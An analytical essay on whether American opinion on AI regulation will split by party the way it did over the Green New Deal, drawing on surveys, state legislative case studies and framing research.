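The Green New Deal, a plan to combine clean energy with jobs and social programmes, shows how quickly opinion can divide by party. In late 2018 hardly anyone had heard of it. When researchers at Yale and George Mason universities described it to voters in a paragraph, 92% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans were in favour, according to MPR News' *Climate wind shift?* (2018). Even among conservative Republicans, support was 57%.

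The researchers surveyed voters again the following spring. Pacific Standard's *Did Fox News Quash Republican Support for the Green New Deal?* gives the sample as 2,018 registered voters and the surveys' end dates as 11 December 2018 and 9 April 2019. Over those four months, the share who had heard at least a little about the plan rose from 17% to 59%, according to Business Insider. Gizmodo reports that support among conservative Republicans had fallen 25 points to 32% by April, while support among moderate Republicans was still 64%.

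Gustafson, Rosenthal and colleagues (2019), in *Changes in Awareness of and Support for the Green New Deal*, found that opposition was strongest among Republicans who had heard "a lot" about the plan, while Democrats supported it however much they had heard. They suggest that politicised media coverage played a part. Only 22% of Republicans who often watched Fox News supported the plan. Those viewers were probably already more conservative, so that figure alone can't show that the channel changed their minds. But differences in who watches Fox can't explain why support fell among conservative Republicans as a whole.

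The plan's contents had also changed. In early 2019 Democrats in Congress turned a loose idea into a resolution that covered other matters too, including collective bargaining and funding for higher education, and some Republicans may have disliked what was in it more than who had written it. To separate these explanations, McConnell (2022), in *'The Green New Deal' as partisan cue*, kept the policies the same and varied only the name. In a survey of 1,203 people in the rural western United States, calling a package of climate and social policies "the Green New Deal" lowered support by 9.1 points. Adding a passage about climate damage in their own region didn't undo the effect.

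McConnell's survey had a response rate below 1%, and rural westerners are more Republican than the country as a whole. Still, a nine-point drop is large for a difference of three words.

Many AI rules are now about as popular as the Green New Deal was in December 2018, when it had 81% support from people who had barely heard of it. The comparison is uncomfortable for campaigners because that support turned out to be worth very little.

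### Four triggers in state legislatures

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) looked for early signs of a partisan split over AI among state legislators. They propose four "partisan triggers": how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy area the issue falls under. They use the term "subsystem shopping" for trying to move a bill into a less divisive policy area to help it pass.

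Their survey, from late 2021 and early 2022, reached only 129 of the 7,355 legislators they emailed. With roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, the margin of error on a party difference is as much as 18 points, so a finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that the parties agree. The larger gaps are more reliable. Formal government regulation of AI was favored by 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans. On police use of AI, 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits, and on autonomous weapons, 65% and 29% did. Yet 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties seem to have shared a general concern about AI while disagreeing about regulation and some specific uses.

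The case studies cover laws in three states.

| State and year | Use of AI | What the bill required | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Risk scores for defendants awaiting trial | Public access to documents and data | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Reviewing job interview videos | Telling applicants and getting their consent | Support from both parties |
| Illinois, 2021 | The same | Reporting applicants' race | Some Republicans opposed |
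| Colorado, 2021 | Insurance pricing | Companies testing their own systems and reporting the results | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | Facial recognition | A pause on new purchases by police and schools | Republicans divided |

In Idaho, a bill on courts' risk-scoring software at first required proof that the software was free of racial bias, and some legislators denied that there was any such bias. The bill's Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, then argued instead that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor. The final bill left out the bias requirement and passed unanimously. A trade group for bail insurers, which lose business when courts use risk scores instead of bail, also helped the bill. Industries that AI threatens can help win Republican votes.

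In Colorado, 12 civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported the insurance bill, while 10 insurance associations and two chambers of commerce were among those who opposed it or wanted radical changes. No academics testified on that bill, but a year later six supported the facial recognition bill. Only two witnesses opposed the second bill, one of them from the software company Clearview AI.

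These cases are too few to show which trigger matters most, since a bill about racial bias also tends to attract civil rights groups and business opponents. The researchers chose only bills that became law, so any that died in a party fight are missing. The policy tool can't be decisive by itself, because more Republicans voted for the Colorado bill that paused purchases than for the much weaker insurance bill, which had no enforcement.

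A simpler pattern fits all five votes. Republican legislators accepted limits on the government's use of AI and a very light duty on private companies, but they resisted heavier duties. Mandatory safety testing is a fairly heavy one. If the pattern holds, Republican legislators will be much harder to win over than Republican voters, most of whom support mandatory testing.

### Does AI share these causes?

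The two parties' leaders ended up on opposite sides on climate, but as of December 2026 Republican leaders are still arguing with one another about AI.

The Trump administration mostly wants fewer rules and no patchwork of state laws. Politico reported in May that the White House had told Republicans in Utah it categorically opposed a state AI safety bill. But the administration has also intervened directly. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A Republican who wants to agree with Trump could therefore use the administration's record to justify either supporting or opposing AI regulation.

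Several prominent Republicans oppose the White House on state AI laws. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida pushed for an AI "bill of rights", but it failed. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, complained of "an unelected federal bureaucrat" interfering with the state. In 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee sank Senator Cruz's proposal for a ten-year halt to state AI laws, saying states had to protect musicians and children until Congress acted. Even Dean Ball, lead author of Trump's AI Action Plan, told Politico that Republican voters "by and large are not buying" the idea that no regulation is best.

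On the left, Sanders and Casar introduced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that Casar has since said that a narrower ban, covering AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress. Newsweek reported that Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech in early December. On Merkley and Stecula's account, such signals could push Republicans toward the opposite position.

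AI differs from climate most in how the companies have behaved. Oil and coal companies paid people to dispute that there was a problem, while the heads of the leading AI companies say publicly that there is one. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed him. Amodei proposed outside testing and government power to block risky training in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), but opposed a general pause. Axios reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies want rules that suit themselves.

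Conservatives in Engagious' first dial tests were unmoved by warnings from businesspeople, even though Republican legislators ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did as sources to listen to on AI. Sacks's accusation gives other conservatives a reason to dismiss such warnings. The industry's super PACs have also spent heavily in elections. A campaign against the evidence, like the one on climate, is possible, but it would have to contradict warnings from the AI industry's own leaders.

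The parties moved further apart on the Green New Deal as people heard more about it, but this hasn't yet happened with AI rules. Most Americans now know something about AI, and the parties still differ little on most safeguards, probably because Republicans who follow the news hear other Republicans argue both for and against them. Pollsters could watch for a change by comparing the party gap among people who have heard a lot about AI policy with the gap among those who have heard little. On climate, the gap was 42 points among people who had heard a lot and 18 points among those who had heard little.

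### Putting a politician's name on an AI rule

No published experiment appears to have randomly attached the name of a real party leader to an AI rule and measured the effect. Toscano and Stone removed the names from their quotations, and Battiston and colleagues used a fictitious politician.

Climate research suggests that party cues might also shift opinion on AI. McConnell cites studies in which these cues changed support for carbon taxes, emissions trading and other climate policies, and notes that a cue from the opposing party has sometimes had more effect than one from a person's own party. The effect may be especially strong for AI, because people rely on cues most when a subject is complicated or unfamiliar.

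The Sanders and Casar bill would make a good test, since most voters supported it in September. Researchers could describe it identically to everyone, but tell one random group that Sanders wrote it and another that a Republican governor supports it. They would need about 480 Republicans in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a nine-point drop like the one McConnell found. Groups that already pay for national polls could easily afford this.

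### Which framings invite sorting?

Arguments about jobs already divide people somewhat, though perhaps more over remedies than over fear. For *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians who would gain and lose from AI, then used latent class analysis to group people who gave similar answers. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, describes four groups, ranging from people who expect AI to help workers and lower prices to people who expect it to replace workers and harm consumers.

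People who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that delay job losses, while optimists preferred help for workers to adapt, such as retraining. These beliefs already lined up with people's party preferences. The researchers conclude that politicians could easily exploit the division. Their conclusion is plausible, but a survey at one point in time can't show whether people got their beliefs from their party or would have held them anyway. Bloom and Makridis found no clear party gap on the risk of losing one's own job until early 2026, and then only a small one. Senator Hawley's attacks on AI in the name of working people also make it harder for Republicans to see the argument as a Democratic one.

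Environmental arguments look riskier, because complaints about AI's carbon emissions raise an issue that already divides the parties by more than 50 points. Complaints about water, noise and electricity bills may be safer, because they don't require anyone to accept climate science and the parties are much closer together on local data centres than on climate. Nobody seems to have tested both kinds of message on each party, so the advice to talk about bills instead of carbon is a reasonable guess. McConnell's experiment suggests that local detail won't offset the effect of a party label on a message.

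The evidence that China divides people is better, but it divides Republicans from one another as well as from Democrats. Republicans are especially keen on export controls, so a campaign for those can use the rivalry with China. A campaign for safety testing probably shouldn't rely on that rivalry, since it is also the administration's main argument for moving fast.

Neither party is clearly identified with concern about extinction from AI. In polls so far, the gaps between the parties are small and point in different directions. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff think that legislators find it easier to agree on a new problem than on one that revives an old quarrel, and extinction from AI is a very new political problem. But unsettled views also leave room for party cues, which have begun to appear. Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, and Trump has raged at "doomers". The wide party gap in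 YouGov's September poll on AI's risks may be an early sign that opinion is dividing by party, although the question wasn't about extinction. If Republicans hear about extinction mainly from Sanders, the warning could become partisan, as the Green New Deal did. Hearing it from Musk and Republican governors as well would make that much less likely.
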